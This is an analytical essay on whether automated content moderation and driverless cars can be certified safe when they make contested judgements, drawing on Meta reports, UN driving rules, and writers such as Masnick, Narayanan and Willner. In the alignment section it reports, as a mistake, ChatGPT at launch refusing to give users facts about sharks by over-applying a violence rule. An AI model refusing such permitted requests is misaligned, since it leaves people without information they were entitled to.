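# Content moderation and self-driving cars: can automated judgement be certified safe against shared rules?

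## What are the two tasks, and what would it mean to certify them?

Content moderation means deciding whether posts or accounts on an online service break its rules or the law, and what to do about those that do. A driverless car drives itself, with no human responsible for watching the road. Software now makes most decisions to remove posts from Facebook, and it drives taxis with nobody at the wheel in several cities.

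Both tasks call for judgement. A moderator has to tell a threat from a joke, and a driver has to guess whether the man at the kerb is about to step out. Mistakes can hurt people. The judgement is sometimes contested, meaning that informed people who apply the same rule in good faith reach different answers. Comparing the two tasks is one way to support the general claim that nobody can show a fully automated system to be reliably safe when it makes contested judgements, at least under rules that the people affected accept. A system is fully automated here if it decides and acts before any human has judged the individual case.

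### From post to decision

Suppose a Facebook user uploads a photograph of a colleague with the caption "someone should shut him up for good". Whether Facebook removes the post depends first on its written policy, the Community Standards, which apply worldwide and forbid bullying and incitement to violence, among other things. Such rules are hard to write. The companies interviewed for *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems* (Winder, Marsden and Rotundo, 2023), a study for the British regulator Ofcom, said it was difficult to define a specific harm precisely.

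Software then compares the upload with material that the company has already judged. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), matching tools look for identical or nearly identical copies of text, links, images, audio and video, and typically remove what they find. This works well against unedited copies. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million re-uploads of the video within days, and its automated systems blocked 1.2 million of those at upload. But users also made more than 800 distinct edits of the footage. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Uses of Automated Systems* describes how a watermark or a change of size made copies harder for YouTube to catch.

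The photograph of the colleague is new, so it matches nothing and goes on to a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories. To build one, a policy team defines the category, people label examples as inside or outside it, and engineers train the model to reproduce the labels. People in the field call these labels the ground truth because they treat them as the correct answers when measuring the model's accuracy. For each new post, the classifier returns a score that in effect estimates how likely the post is to break a given rule. A large language model can do the same job when given the written policy and the post together.

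Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate system that takes the model's prediction and deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a human reviewer. The action depends on cut-off scores, called thresholds. A service might remove everything scored above 0.95, leave everything below 0.4 alone, and have people review the rest.

Unless the software's scores perfectly separate posts that break a rule from those that don't, moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and somebody has to decide which is worse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts break a rule, and leave human review aside. With a high threshold, the software might remove 70 posts, 60 of them rightly. That makes 10 false positives (posts removed although the rule allows them) and 40 false negatives (posts missed although the rule forbids them). With a lower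 threshold, the same model might remove 290 posts, 90 of them rightly, which makes 200 false positives and 10 false negatives. Winder and colleagues add that a developer could cheat by widening the middle "unsure" band during training and claiming a perfect record on the remaining posts. In live use, the cost of human reviewers limits this.

Published error rates also depend heavily on the denominator. Meta reports precision, the share of removals that were correct, which it estimates by having people label a sample. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong. In the third quarter of 2025, about one removal in ten was wrong, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also put mistaken removals at less than 0.1%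 of everything people posted. Both figures describe the same mistakes, and neither counts the violations that Meta missed. To measure those, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks a rule. By this measure, adult nudity on Facebook stood at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

The caption about the colleague would quite possibly fall in the middle band. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) gives bullying as an example of a policy where the software may have low confidence, because so much depends on how the people involved know each other. Such posts go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass hard cases on to specialists.

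How often does a human get involved before a removal? In the first half of 2025 Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and similar items in the EU, 19.3 million of them by automated means. The share varied enormously with the type of violation:

| Type of violation | Share of removals by automated means |
|---|---|
| Spam | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% |
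| Violence and incitement | 11% |

These percentages, calculated from the counts in Meta's report, leave out the automated decisions in which software scored a post and left it up without human review.

A user who loses a post can ask for another review, and may then be able to appeal to the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta set up to rule on selected cases. In the same six months, Facebook received 2.25 million complaints about removals in the EU and restored 786,034 items, or about 35 for every 100 complaints. The ratio is rough because some complaints and restorations concern earlier periods, and Meta warns that restoring a post does not always mean its removal was an error. Still, a wrongly removed post can be put back, usually with modest harm done, while a crash caused by a driver misjudging a gap in traffic can't be undone.

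### A left turn

A driverless car is waiting at a junction to turn left across oncoming traffic, in a country that drives on the right. A van is approaching, and a pedestrian is standing beside the road the car would turn into.

The car first senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each sensor gives a partial and noisy picture. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) explains that the system must combine these signals into a model of its surroundings, send commands to the vehicle's controls, and complete the whole cycle within strict time limits. The model of this junction might contain a van 70 metres away travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian standing still.

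The software next predicts what the van and the pedestrian will do. At 50 km/h the van arrives in about 5 seconds, but if it is really doing 60 it arrives in 4.2. The pedestrian may wait or walk. The software assigns a probability to each of these futures, and a planner then compares possible paths and timings for the car, weighing the risk of a collision against traffic law, comfort and progress. If the turn takes 4 seconds, going now leaves about a second to spare if the van is doing 50, and 0.2 seconds if it is doing 60. Most people would want the car to wait, but a car that always waits for a perfect gap can block a junction for minutes, and the drivers behind it may start to take risks.

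So driving also has thresholds. Braking hard for a plastic bag is the equivalent of a false positive, and failing to brake for a child is the equivalent of a false negative. After the planner chooses a path, the control software turns it into steering, braking and acceleration. The loop repeats many times a second, so the car can still stop if the pedestrian steps out halfway through the turn. Some newer designs use a single neural network for several of these stages, which makes each stage harder to inspect separately.

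The last component is the fallback. If a camera fails in the middle of the turn, the car has to reach a reasonably safe state without help, for instance by clearing the junction and pulling over. International rule-makers treat this as something to document in advance. A June 2026 proposal, listed in *ADS* (2026) on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, concerns how manufacturers describe a system's response to failures, including fallback, backup components and the withdrawal of automated functions.

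Responsibility for the fallback is also central to the industry's levels of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to the roles of the human and the machine. At levels 1 and 2, the software helps with steering, speed or both while a human supervises. At level 3, the software drives, but a person must take over when alerted. At level 4, the software also handles the fallback. Only levels 4 and 5 are therefore driverless, and they differ in their operating domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. A level 4 taxi might serve only the mapped streets of one city and stay in the depot when it snows, while a level 5 car would go anywhere a competent human could drive. The robotaxis in service in 2026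 are level 4.

That restriction makes certification much easier. An examiner can list, at least roughly, the conditions inside a level 4 domain and sample from them, whereas level 5 sets no limits on what the list would have to cover. A level records what the manufacturer intended, not how good the system is. *Unsafe At Any Level*, a critique of the whole scheme in Communications of the ACM, cites the standard's own statement that levels are "assigned, rather than measured".

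Moderation has no exact counterpart to the operating domain. A taxi company can keep its cars out of the snow, but a social network cannot prevent its users from inventing new insults. The network can limit the kinds of decision its software makes alone. The gap between 99% automation for spam and 15% for bullying looks like such a limit, but the company sets it for itself and can change it at any time.

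### Certification

Certification is an independent finding that a system meets a stated standard, based on evidence that others can check. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) likewise defines it as a determination by an independent body that a system complies with regulations. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each new model with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only if it consistently beats existing methods. This may well be a demanding test, but it is not certification, because Meta chose the benchmark, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

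Certification usually takes one of three forms, and the simplest is a test against a fixed requirement. A car's brakes must stop it from a given speed within a given distance, and any competent laboratory can repeat the measurement. A similar test for moderation software would require it to match the labels on, say, 95% of a set of labelled posts. Such tests are clear and hard to dispute, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to include, and a developer who knows those cases can tune the system to pass.

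Another form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The developer writes the argument and an outside assessor looks for flaws in it. A safety case can cover far more than a fixed test can, including what happens when a sensor fails in fog. But it depends more on the assessor's judgement, so two assessors may disagree about whether the evidence is good enough.

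An audit of the organisation examines the company rather than its product. It checks whether the company investigates incidents and who can stop a release when tests go badly. An audit can give some assurance about next year's software update, which no test of today's version can, but a well-run company can still build an unsafe car.

Regulators often combine the three. The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, require audited safety management systems and credible test environments (UN News, 2026). They also require a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, contrasts with a single performance metric. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the underlying standard in the January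 draft is that automated systems must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". For moderation, EU law makes the largest services pay for yearly outside audits of their compliance, but it sets no pass mark for classifiers.

Any certification needs an agreed standard and enough evidence that the system meets it. Both are easy to get for brakes. In 2020, Topcu and colleagues found that autonomous systems in general had neither. It was unclear how to write the specifications, and complete assurance required deployment at scale, which itself required assurance. Driverless taxis have since gone into regular service and the UN has agreed a text, so that finding is now dated, at least for cars.

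A field can have plenty of one of the two needs and too little of the other. Moderation involves a vast number of decisions, since people post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter, but another billion labelled captions would not settle whether the caption about the colleague was a threat. Driving can have the opposite problem, since even a perfectly clear rule about left turns would not show that a car obeys it on the rare foggy evening when a camera fails.

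## What exactly is the argument, and who makes it?

The technology writer Wendy Grossman compared content moderation with self-driving cars in *Hate week* (2017), part of her weekly column net.wars. That week the Guardian was reporting on leaked guides and training manuals for Facebook's moderators. Grossman predicted that in about ten years someone would leak the rules for how driverless cars treat the people they encounter, and that these would look like the same "mess of contradictions and bizarre value judgements". A repost on the website Cybersalon dates the column to 2007, but Grossman's own site dates it to 26 May 2017, which also fits her figure of 1.94 billion Facebook users.

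Grossman argued that such rules build up in patches, as a company makes a mistake, people complain, and the company adds a rule. Facebook removed the 1972 news photograph of Kim Phuc, a naked nine-year-old running from a napalm attack, and put it back after an international outcry. Holocaust denial was illegal in 14 countries, and Facebook blocked it in the four that took legal action. Readers who don't know the history behind each patch see an arbitrary list. To automate moderation, she argued, a company would have to extract general principles from these patches, "a grammar of acceptable human behavior", and apply them in contexts nobody had foreseen.

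She doubted that a car's real rules would look anything like the Moral Machine, an MIT experiment on the ethical principles people want such cars to follow. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* gives a technical reason to agree. The experiment's dilemmas descend from the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who dies and knows exactly what each choice will do. According to the paper, driving software will probably work without that certainty, by estimating the probabilities of what is happening around it and picking the action with the best expected value. The moral choices would then lie in the numbers assigned to how bad each outcome is. If so, a leak might contain a table of weights or a trained network instead of Grossman's list of odd rules, and outsiders would find it harder to read.

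Two weeks earlier, net.wars had pointed out that both industries also relied on people in the background. Google and Facebook used subcontracted workers to rate and review content, Uber's test cars needed a human to step in about every 0.8 miles, and Waymo's needed help about every 5,000 miles. Grossman thought the companies wanted to use these people only until the systems could work without them.

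She called moderation "a genuinely hard problem" and had some sympathy for Facebook, but she did not call either task impossible to automate, and she did not write about certification. To conclude from her column that such systems cannot be certified, a reader has to add several steps.

### The promises of 2016 to 2018

Companies in both fields were making large promises at the time. In August 2016, Ford said it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years, first for ride-hailing and later for sale to consumers (Durbin 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). BMW had promised an entirely autonomous vehicle by the same year, according to MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car*. But Ford specified on its website that its car would work "within geo-fenced areas", meaning zones with a fixed boundary,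 so it was promising a level 4 taxi rather than a car that could go anywhere. Both carmakers missed the date, although other companies now run driverless taxis within similar boundaries.

Mark Zuckerberg made the equivalent promise for moderation on 10 April 2018, when Senator John Thune asked him how Facebook told hate speech from legitimate political argument. According to the congressional hearing record, Zuckerberg said that of the ISIS and al-Qaeda material Facebook took down, software already flagged 99% before any human saw it. He said hate speech was harder because it was so "linguistically nuanced", but he was optimistic that AI tools would be able to detect some of those nuances within five to ten years, which would be by April 2028 at the latest.

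In his answer to Thune, Zuckerberg promised only more accurate flagging, and he said that Facebook would have more than 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of the year. People tend to remember a bigger promise. In AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recall him telling Congress that AI tools would take care of hate speech and much else.

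Even this version had doubters. Quartz quoted Delip Rao, a co-founder of the Fake News Challenge, who thought the timeline was unrealistic. Mevan Babakar of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought it was realistic, but asked who would decide what counted as hate speech. The software of the day was crude. Perspective, a tool from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, rated "garbage truck" 78% toxic and "race war now" 24%.

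In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that an AI, "not a person", did more than 95% of Facebook's hate speech removals, as Feerst recounts in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's EU figures for the first half of 2025, in which automated means accounted for 49% of removals for hateful conduct. The earlier number may include posts that software found and people then judged.

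A missed date shows that a company misjudged how long the engineering would take, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone could certify the finished product. A company that met its date would still have to show that its product was safe.

### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To certify a system as reliably safe, an assessor needs a standard that the people affected accept, and enough evidence that the system meets it.
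2. Contested judgements have no such standard, because even informed people disagree about what the rule requires.
3. Nobody can list all the rare cases in advance, so no set of tests can supply enough evidence.
4. Therefore nobody can certify a fully automated system that makes contested judgements.

Given premise 1, either premise 2 or premise 3 is enough for the conclusion, so a critic has to answer both. Rare cases would still support the conclusion even if traffic law were perfectly clear, and disagreement would still support it even if engineers could test software on every kind of post.

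The argument also has a gap, because none of the three premises is specific to automation. Human moderators disagree with each other, and human drivers meet situations that no examiner thought of, yet governments license drivers after a short road test. As it stands, the argument rules out certifying people as well. To apply only to full automation, it needs a further premise that a person who judges the individual case makes up for the missing standard or the missing evidence. Perhaps a moderator can ask what the poster meant, or a driver can answer for a mistake in court.

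### Who supports which premise

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) gives the fullest defence of the need for an agreed standard. It argues that people have to agree, for each AI system, on what would count as safe. The paper distinguishes normative uncertainty, where a right answer exists but the system has yet to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have no prior standard or consensus for the system to learn. More data will help a car that lacks the local speed limit, but it will not settle how pushy the car should be at a busy junction if the town has never agreed on that.

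An earlier version, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019), illustrates the problem with a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) loaded public arrest photographs into the service and searched them for members of Congress. Rekognition wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for police use. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold below the level recommended for such a high-risk task. The two sides could have agreed about every match and still disagreed about safety, because the ACLU was asking whether the public was protected and Amazon whether the product worked as designed.

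Dobbe and colleagues mention driverless cars only in passing, but they give a good example. Although Waymo regularly published safety reports, residents of Phoenix were angry because nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part in a test.

Even so, Dobbe and colleagues do not say that certification is impossible. They want developers to negotiate the standard with the people affected, give them ways to object, and keep open the option of not building the system at all. If such negotiations can succeed, premise 2 describes an unfinished task rather than a permanent fact.

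Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, is more pessimistic. In *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* he argues that "content moderation at scale is impossible to do well". The name alludes to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no ranked voting system can meet a short list of fairness conditions all at once. Masnick offers three observations rather than a proof: people whose posts get removed will be annoyed, moderation depends on subjective judgement, and at scale even a tiny error rate produces a huge number of errors. At 99.9% accuracy, a site that receives 350 million photographs a day would make 350,000 mistakes a day.

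The arithmetic is right but doesn't bear much on certification, which can set an acceptable rate of error. Governments license human drivers even though they have thousands of crashes a day. The point about subjectivity matters more. Masnick reports that he and his colleagues once gave eight cases to moderation specialists at a conference, who were not unanimous on any of them.

Notes on what seems to be the same exercise, *You Make the Call* (2018), record the vote on one case. A user called "Grand Wizard Smith", whose photo shows a person in a Ku Klux Klan hood, posts a notice about a volunteer highway clean-up. The site's terms ban organised hate groups that advocate violence. More than 40 people voted to remove the post, 12 to leave it alone, 12 to leave it up with a warning and 18 to escalate it. The experts were split, but the vote overstates how much they disagreed about the rule.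 One reason for escalating was that the problem was the account, and a frontline moderator might only be able to remove the post. Requiring 80 people to agree unanimously is also a very severe test.

Masnick says that companies can do better and should not give up. His theorem applies equally to human moderators and software, so it cannot show that automation makes moderation worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their book AI Snake Oil that AI can implement a policy but people have to make it. Once people have labelled thousands of examples of acceptable and unacceptable nudity, a model can learn where the boundary is. Deciding where to put the boundary is harder, and people have to keep reconsidering it as new posts appear. In *AI Snake Oil* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview about the book, Narayanan returns to the photograph of Kim Phuc. Facebook's policy staff had discussed that very photograph,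 included it in moderators' training materials and decided that it had to be removed, so better image recognition would not have kept it up. Narayanan had previously assumed that a clumsy classifier removed it.

Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content rules and later led trust and safety at OpenAI, takes almost the opposite view. In a talk transcribed in *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI* (Iyer, 2024), he says that people argue about values because everyone has some, but the bottleneck is sorting posts correctly. His example is the same photograph. People can easily agree that Pulitzer-winning pictures should stay up, but it is hard to get every moderator to recognise them. Within a week or two, Willner and a few engineers got GPT-4 to match his decisions more than 90% of the time. If he is right, much apparent disagreement is poor execution, which better models will reduce.

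Narayanan's argument is stronger for this photograph, because Facebook recognised the picture and removed it on purpose. Willner's test also shows only that a model can follow his reading of the rules, which other people might reject. Willner himself expects more fights about values once software gets good at sorting. Feerst describes the underlying mistake as confusing "a subjectivity problem for an accuracy problem".

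None of this automatically applies to driving. Narayanan's slides, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, list hate speech detection and essay grading under "automating judgment", a category in which AI "will never be perfect" because reasonable people can disagree. The slides explicitly exclude robotics from their categories. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports one researcher's view that the standard for cars already exists in the social contract around driving, which should apply to automated vehicles too.

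Writers on driving worry more about rare cases. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, argues in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* that unusual circumstances often confound machine learning, and that complicated domains produce more of them. A LessWrong forum post, *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* (kraemahz, 2022), asks whether level 5 driving would need artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software with the full range of human mental abilities. It lists sinkholes, landslide debris and hostile acts, such as boxing the car in, throwing paint at its sensors or posing as road workers to steal its cargo.

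The commenters were not convinced. One replied that human drivers don't handle these situations well either, and that the car should follow the rules people actually observe instead of the written ones. Another pointed out that a car only has to make decisions that humans make in a few seconds, and gave a good example of an unwritten rule. In Karachi, a driver waiting at a red light on an empty road may pull away to avoid being robbed when a motorcycle tries to stop alongside.

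The post accepts that companies like Waymo can already operate in constrained urban environments, so its question is about level 5. Restricting where a taxi operates would keep it away from landslides, but not from people who might use paint to interfere with it. Even if level 5 did need general intelligence, that would make it hard to build, not impossible to certify. The objection that it needs general intelligence also weakens as AI improves.

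Grossman is the only one of these writers who makes the whole comparison. The others each supply a part:

| Source | Field | Premise supported | Own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman | Both | No agreed standard; rare cases | Automation needs general principles that nobody has |
| Dobbe and colleagues | AI in general | Need for a standard; none agreed | Developers should negotiate one with those affected |
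| Masnick | Moderation | No agreed standard | Nobody can moderate well at scale |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Moderation and similar judgements | No agreed standard | People must draw the line; software can apply it |
| Marcus | Driving | Rare cases | Unusual situations remain unsolved |
| kraemahz | Driving | Rare cases | Level 5 may need general intelligence |

### How strong is the conclusion?

"Nobody can certify it" could mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

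The weakest version of the argument is that nobody has certified such a system yet. A single certificate from an independent body, under an accepted standard, would refute this version. The argument also gives no reason to think the next attempt will fail.

A stronger version is that nobody can certify such a system under present rules. Even a flawless system would go uncertified, because the rules either set no standard for it or provide no accepted way to show that it complies. Lawmakers can make this version false by writing better rules. Moderation software in the EU is roughly in this position, since the law sets no pass mark for it. For self-driving cars, however, the UN rules of June 2026 set a standard and specify what evidence a manufacturer must produce, though this does not settle whether the people affected accept that standard.

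The strongest version of the argument is that certification is impossible whatever the rules and however much evidence anyone collects. That would be true only if disagreement ruled out every standard people might accept, or if rare cases made every kind of evidence inadequate. Both seem too strong as general claims. People often accept a procedure while disputing its results, as football fans do with referees. Grossman describes something similar in the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that acts against child abuse images. It judges only whether an image is illegal, and the police and eventually the courts can check its judgement. As for rare cases, an insurer can estimate how often houses burn down without listing every cause of fire. Similarly, a long enough record could be used to estimate how often driverless cars crash, as long as the cars and the roads stayed much the same.

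None of these writers defends the strongest version of the argument for both content moderation and self-driving cars. Masnick comes closest, but his claim is about moderation alone, and he says only that it is impossible to please everybody.

A separate objection would still apply if automated moderation were certified safe. The abstract of *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* says that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, "it is not clear that we should".

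### From moderation to AI alignment

In the same talk, Willner extended the problem to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers often train a language model by collecting prompts and responses, marking which responses are desirable, and adjusting the model to produce more like them. People do the marking in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and another model does it in reinforcement learning from AI feedback. According to Iyer's transcript, Willner sees the marking in both cases as the same task moderators do, sorting text into acceptable and unacceptable under a policy. He adds that developers' other controls mostly amount to moderating what users type in and what the model writes back.

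Automated systems also seem to make the same kinds of mistakes as human moderators. Willner recalls that ChatGPT at launch would not give users facts about sharks, because OpenAI had trained it to treat violence as bad and it applied this far too broadly. A human moderator makes the same kind of error by removing a news photograph as nudity.

If premise 2 is true of moderation, it should also be true of this part of alignment. People who cannot agree on which posts are hateful will probably not agree on which questions a chatbot should refuse to answer. Dobbe and colleagues make a similar objection from theory, that work on alignment assumes a precise description of human values already exists and can be found. The extension to alignment is limited, though, because Willner was describing the methods of March 2024, and some training uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems,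 which don't depend on contested labels. Willner sees the overlap as hopeful, since better classification would help with both problems.

Others have looked to cars for lessons about AI safety. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that language models and driving systems both make statistical guesses about what comes next, and that neither understands the situation it is in. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers both subjects, focuses more on how people argue about safety. *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry* (Lee, 2024) opens with a 2016 survey that asked whether it was acceptable for a car to swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle, given that its passenger was more likely to survive than the rider. Lee says that a productive safety debate "needs to get specific". For cars, that could mean asking how often they hit motorcyclists,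 and on what kinds of road, before asking when they should swerve into a wall to avoid one.

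## Do people agree on what a moderation rule requires?

Lawyers were arguing about whether people can agree on what a rule requires long before the internet. Their standard example, which is much simpler than anything in Facebook's rulebook, comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". Logic cannot settle these cases, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding them, and the decision can be reasonable without being the only one the rule allows.

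Lon Fuller (1958) replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* that even the core depends on more than the meaning of words. In one of his examples, local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is certainly a vehicle, but whoever wrote the rule probably did not want to keep it out. His other example was a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. Another settles down with a blanket and pillow, and the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the first man has slept, but the lawmakers probably had the second in mind. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller had little quarrel with the idea of a penumbra but disputed that language alone could fix the core.

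Moderators face both problems. They face the roller-skate problem when they decide whether an insult is harsh enough to count as hate speech. The photograph of Kim Phuc is more like Fuller's truck, because it certainly shows a naked child, but it is unclear whether a rule against nudity should apply to it.

### No vehicles in the park

David Turner turned Hart's example into an online game. Players read the rule and some instructions for interpreting it, then say whether each case breaks it. Dan Luu analysed the results in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*. The 36,902 players gave 9,432 distinct sets of answers, and only 11.7% gave the most common set. The next two sets, with 8.5% and 6.5%, differed only on whether a broken wartime tank in a memorial violated the rule, a case almost identical to Fuller's truck. No other set got more than about 1%. The median player gave exactly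 the same answers as just 0.16% of the others, or about 60 people.

Many players thought the game was easy. The top comment on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, called the answers "crystal-clear". Another user, Michael Chermside, replied that the test of a clear rule is whether different people give the same answers, not whether they feel sure.

The players chose to take part, and most of them came from Hacker News. Luu argues that these readers are more alike than the general public, so a broader sample would agree even less. That may be right, but the game could also have attracted people who enjoy arguing about edge cases. The players were also untrained, and training would probably have made their answers more alike.

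The 11.7% figure also makes the disagreement sound worse than it is. Suppose a game has ten questions, 80% of players give the majority answer to each, and their answers to different questions are independent. Then only about 11% of players (0.8¹⁰) would give the majority answer to all ten. With twenty questions and 90% agreement on each, it would be about 12%. Real answers are not independent, because a player who reads the rule literally in one case will tend to do so in the next. But the example shows that very few players may agree on every question even when a large majority agrees on each one.

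Agreement on single questions is the better guide for a moderator, who decides one post at a time. But a certifier needs a whole answer key, and 88% of Turner's players would have objected to at least one answer in the most popular key.

### What trained reviewers do

In the talk that Iyer transcribed, Dave Willner describes a test from his time at Facebook. Twelve full-time employees had spent a year reporting child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. Facebook gave them a set of material and asked them to decide, without talking to each other, which items they would report. They agreed about 40% of the time. Willner had expected this to be the easiest subject to agree on, and he says people agreed even less on most others.

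He did not say what he counted as agreement, but he probably meant that all twelve employees gave the same answer on about 40% of the items. He cannot have meant how often an average pair agreed, because even if the twelve split six against six on every item, 30 of the 66 pairs, or 45%, would still agree. Each employee may have been quite reliable. If each independently gave the right answer 93% of the time, all twelve would be right on about 42% of items. The 40% figure also rests on one man's recollection of an internal exercise.

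Willner's other example is harder to explain as occasional mistakes. Facebook's nudity rules listed specific things to remove, then added anything else that was "sexually explicit". When the company first outsourced moderation to India, the moderators immediately began removing photographs of people kissing and holding hands, because that was how they understood the rule.

Reviewers have also disagreed about single posts. In May 2023 a Pakistani news outlet posted a video of a politician telling parliament that the country would not heal until public officials, including the military, were "hanged". According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's software flagged the post 45 times between June and September. Two human reviewers reached opposite conclusions about whether it broke the rule against inciting violence. Meta's specialists then decided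 to leave it up. The Board agreed, because the politician was speaking figuratively and had included himself among the guilty, and because the outlet was reporting the speech to inform people. When the outlet posted the video, the rule's exception for raising awareness appeared only in Meta's internal guidance, so users could not have read the full rule.

Reviewers can also agree with each other and be wrong. In a case about a news report on the Taliban, two reviewers both decided that a post praised a terrorist organisation. The Oversight Board disagreed but found their decision understandable, because Meta defined "praise" so broadly. The Board's cases show how disagreements arise but not how often, because the Board chooses which cases to hear and Meta refers some to it for their difficulty.

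### Differences between countries

Any standard based on Facebook's worldwide rules would have to be acceptable to people in very different places. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries, including Brazil, Egypt, India and the United States. Each person rated a random half of 66 kinds of harmful post. For each kind, they said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately.

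No two countries ranked the 66 kinds of content in the same order. They disagreed most about posts selling marijuana and least about clickbait, which came last or second to last in every country. For 18 of the 66 kinds, the highest and lowest rankings were at least 33 places apart.

Countries agreed most about the worst and the mildest harms and least about those in the middle. The method itself produces some of this pattern, because a harm that ranks near the top or bottom on average can't vary much in rank between countries. The rankings were also similar, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.89 for every pair of countries (1 would mean identical rankings). And people were judging how bad a post was, not whether it broke a rule. An Egyptian and an American might agree that a post advertises marijuana even if they disagree about how bad that is. The survey is therefore better evidence that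 people would want different rules than that they would read the same rule differently.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), a study of eight world regions, comes closer to testing how people read a rule. It reports significant differences in what people found offensive between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, and the regional effect remained after accounting for age, gender and economic status. When the researchers gave people a definition of "offensive", the differences shrank but did not disappear. The gap also varies with the countries compared. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) notes that Americans agree more with British people than with Singaporeans about which posts are hateful.

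### Subjectivity or accuracy?

People who accept this evidence still disagree about what it means. Feerst warns against confusing a subjectivity problem with an accuracy problem. Engineers can make software better at telling dogs from muffins in pictures, he says, because people agree on which is which. For hate speech, he expects three well-meaning civic groups to give four definitions. If 50 people can't agree on whether a post breaks a rule, he argues, automation will only produce the same controversial results faster and in greater volume.

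Willner thinks that people often agree on what a rule is meant to do but make mistakes when they sort content under it. He says a written policy can only be about five or six pages long, because moderators cannot use a hundred-page document to make a thousand decisions a day. They read the rules, form a rough idea of them and work from that until someone corrects them. Classifiers trained on their decisions copy their mistakes, but a language model can consult the full policy every time. Willner accepts that some remarks cannot be judged without knowing the two people involved. Calling someone an elephant, for example, could mean that they are fat, wise or Republican.

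One way to separate problems of accuracy from problems of subjectivity is to give everyone the facts they lack and a clear rule, then ask them again. The problem was accuracy if their answers converge, and at least partly subjectivity if they still disagree. No study has done exactly this for the examples that Feerst and Willner discuss, but some evidence comes close.

**Breastfeeding photos.** Willner says that the difficulty with these photos is telling them apart from other nudity, and that whether mothers should be able to post them is not a very interesting policy question. A 2018 episode of the podcast Radiolab, quoted in Techdirt's *Post No Evil*, traced how Facebook tried to make the distinction. The site had banned nudity without defining it. A team of 12 first decided that a breast counted as nude if the nipple and areola were visible. That allowed photos in which the baby blocked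 the view, but the team still had to decide about a bare-breasted woman with a baby asleep on her chest. It decided that breastfeeding required the baby's lips to touch the nipple. Then pictures arrived of a grown woman with a teenage-looking boy, so the team added an age limit that ruled out any child who looked able to walk.

Each clause made the rule easier to apply consistently, which supports Willner. But some children walk at a year old, and as the episode points out, the World Health Organization recommends breastfeeding for longer than that. Facebook kept removing photos that mothers thought it should allow. Software that applied the walking test perfectly would have removed the same photos. People had agreed on the general aim, but they disagreed about values again when the team had to say exactly where the exception ended.

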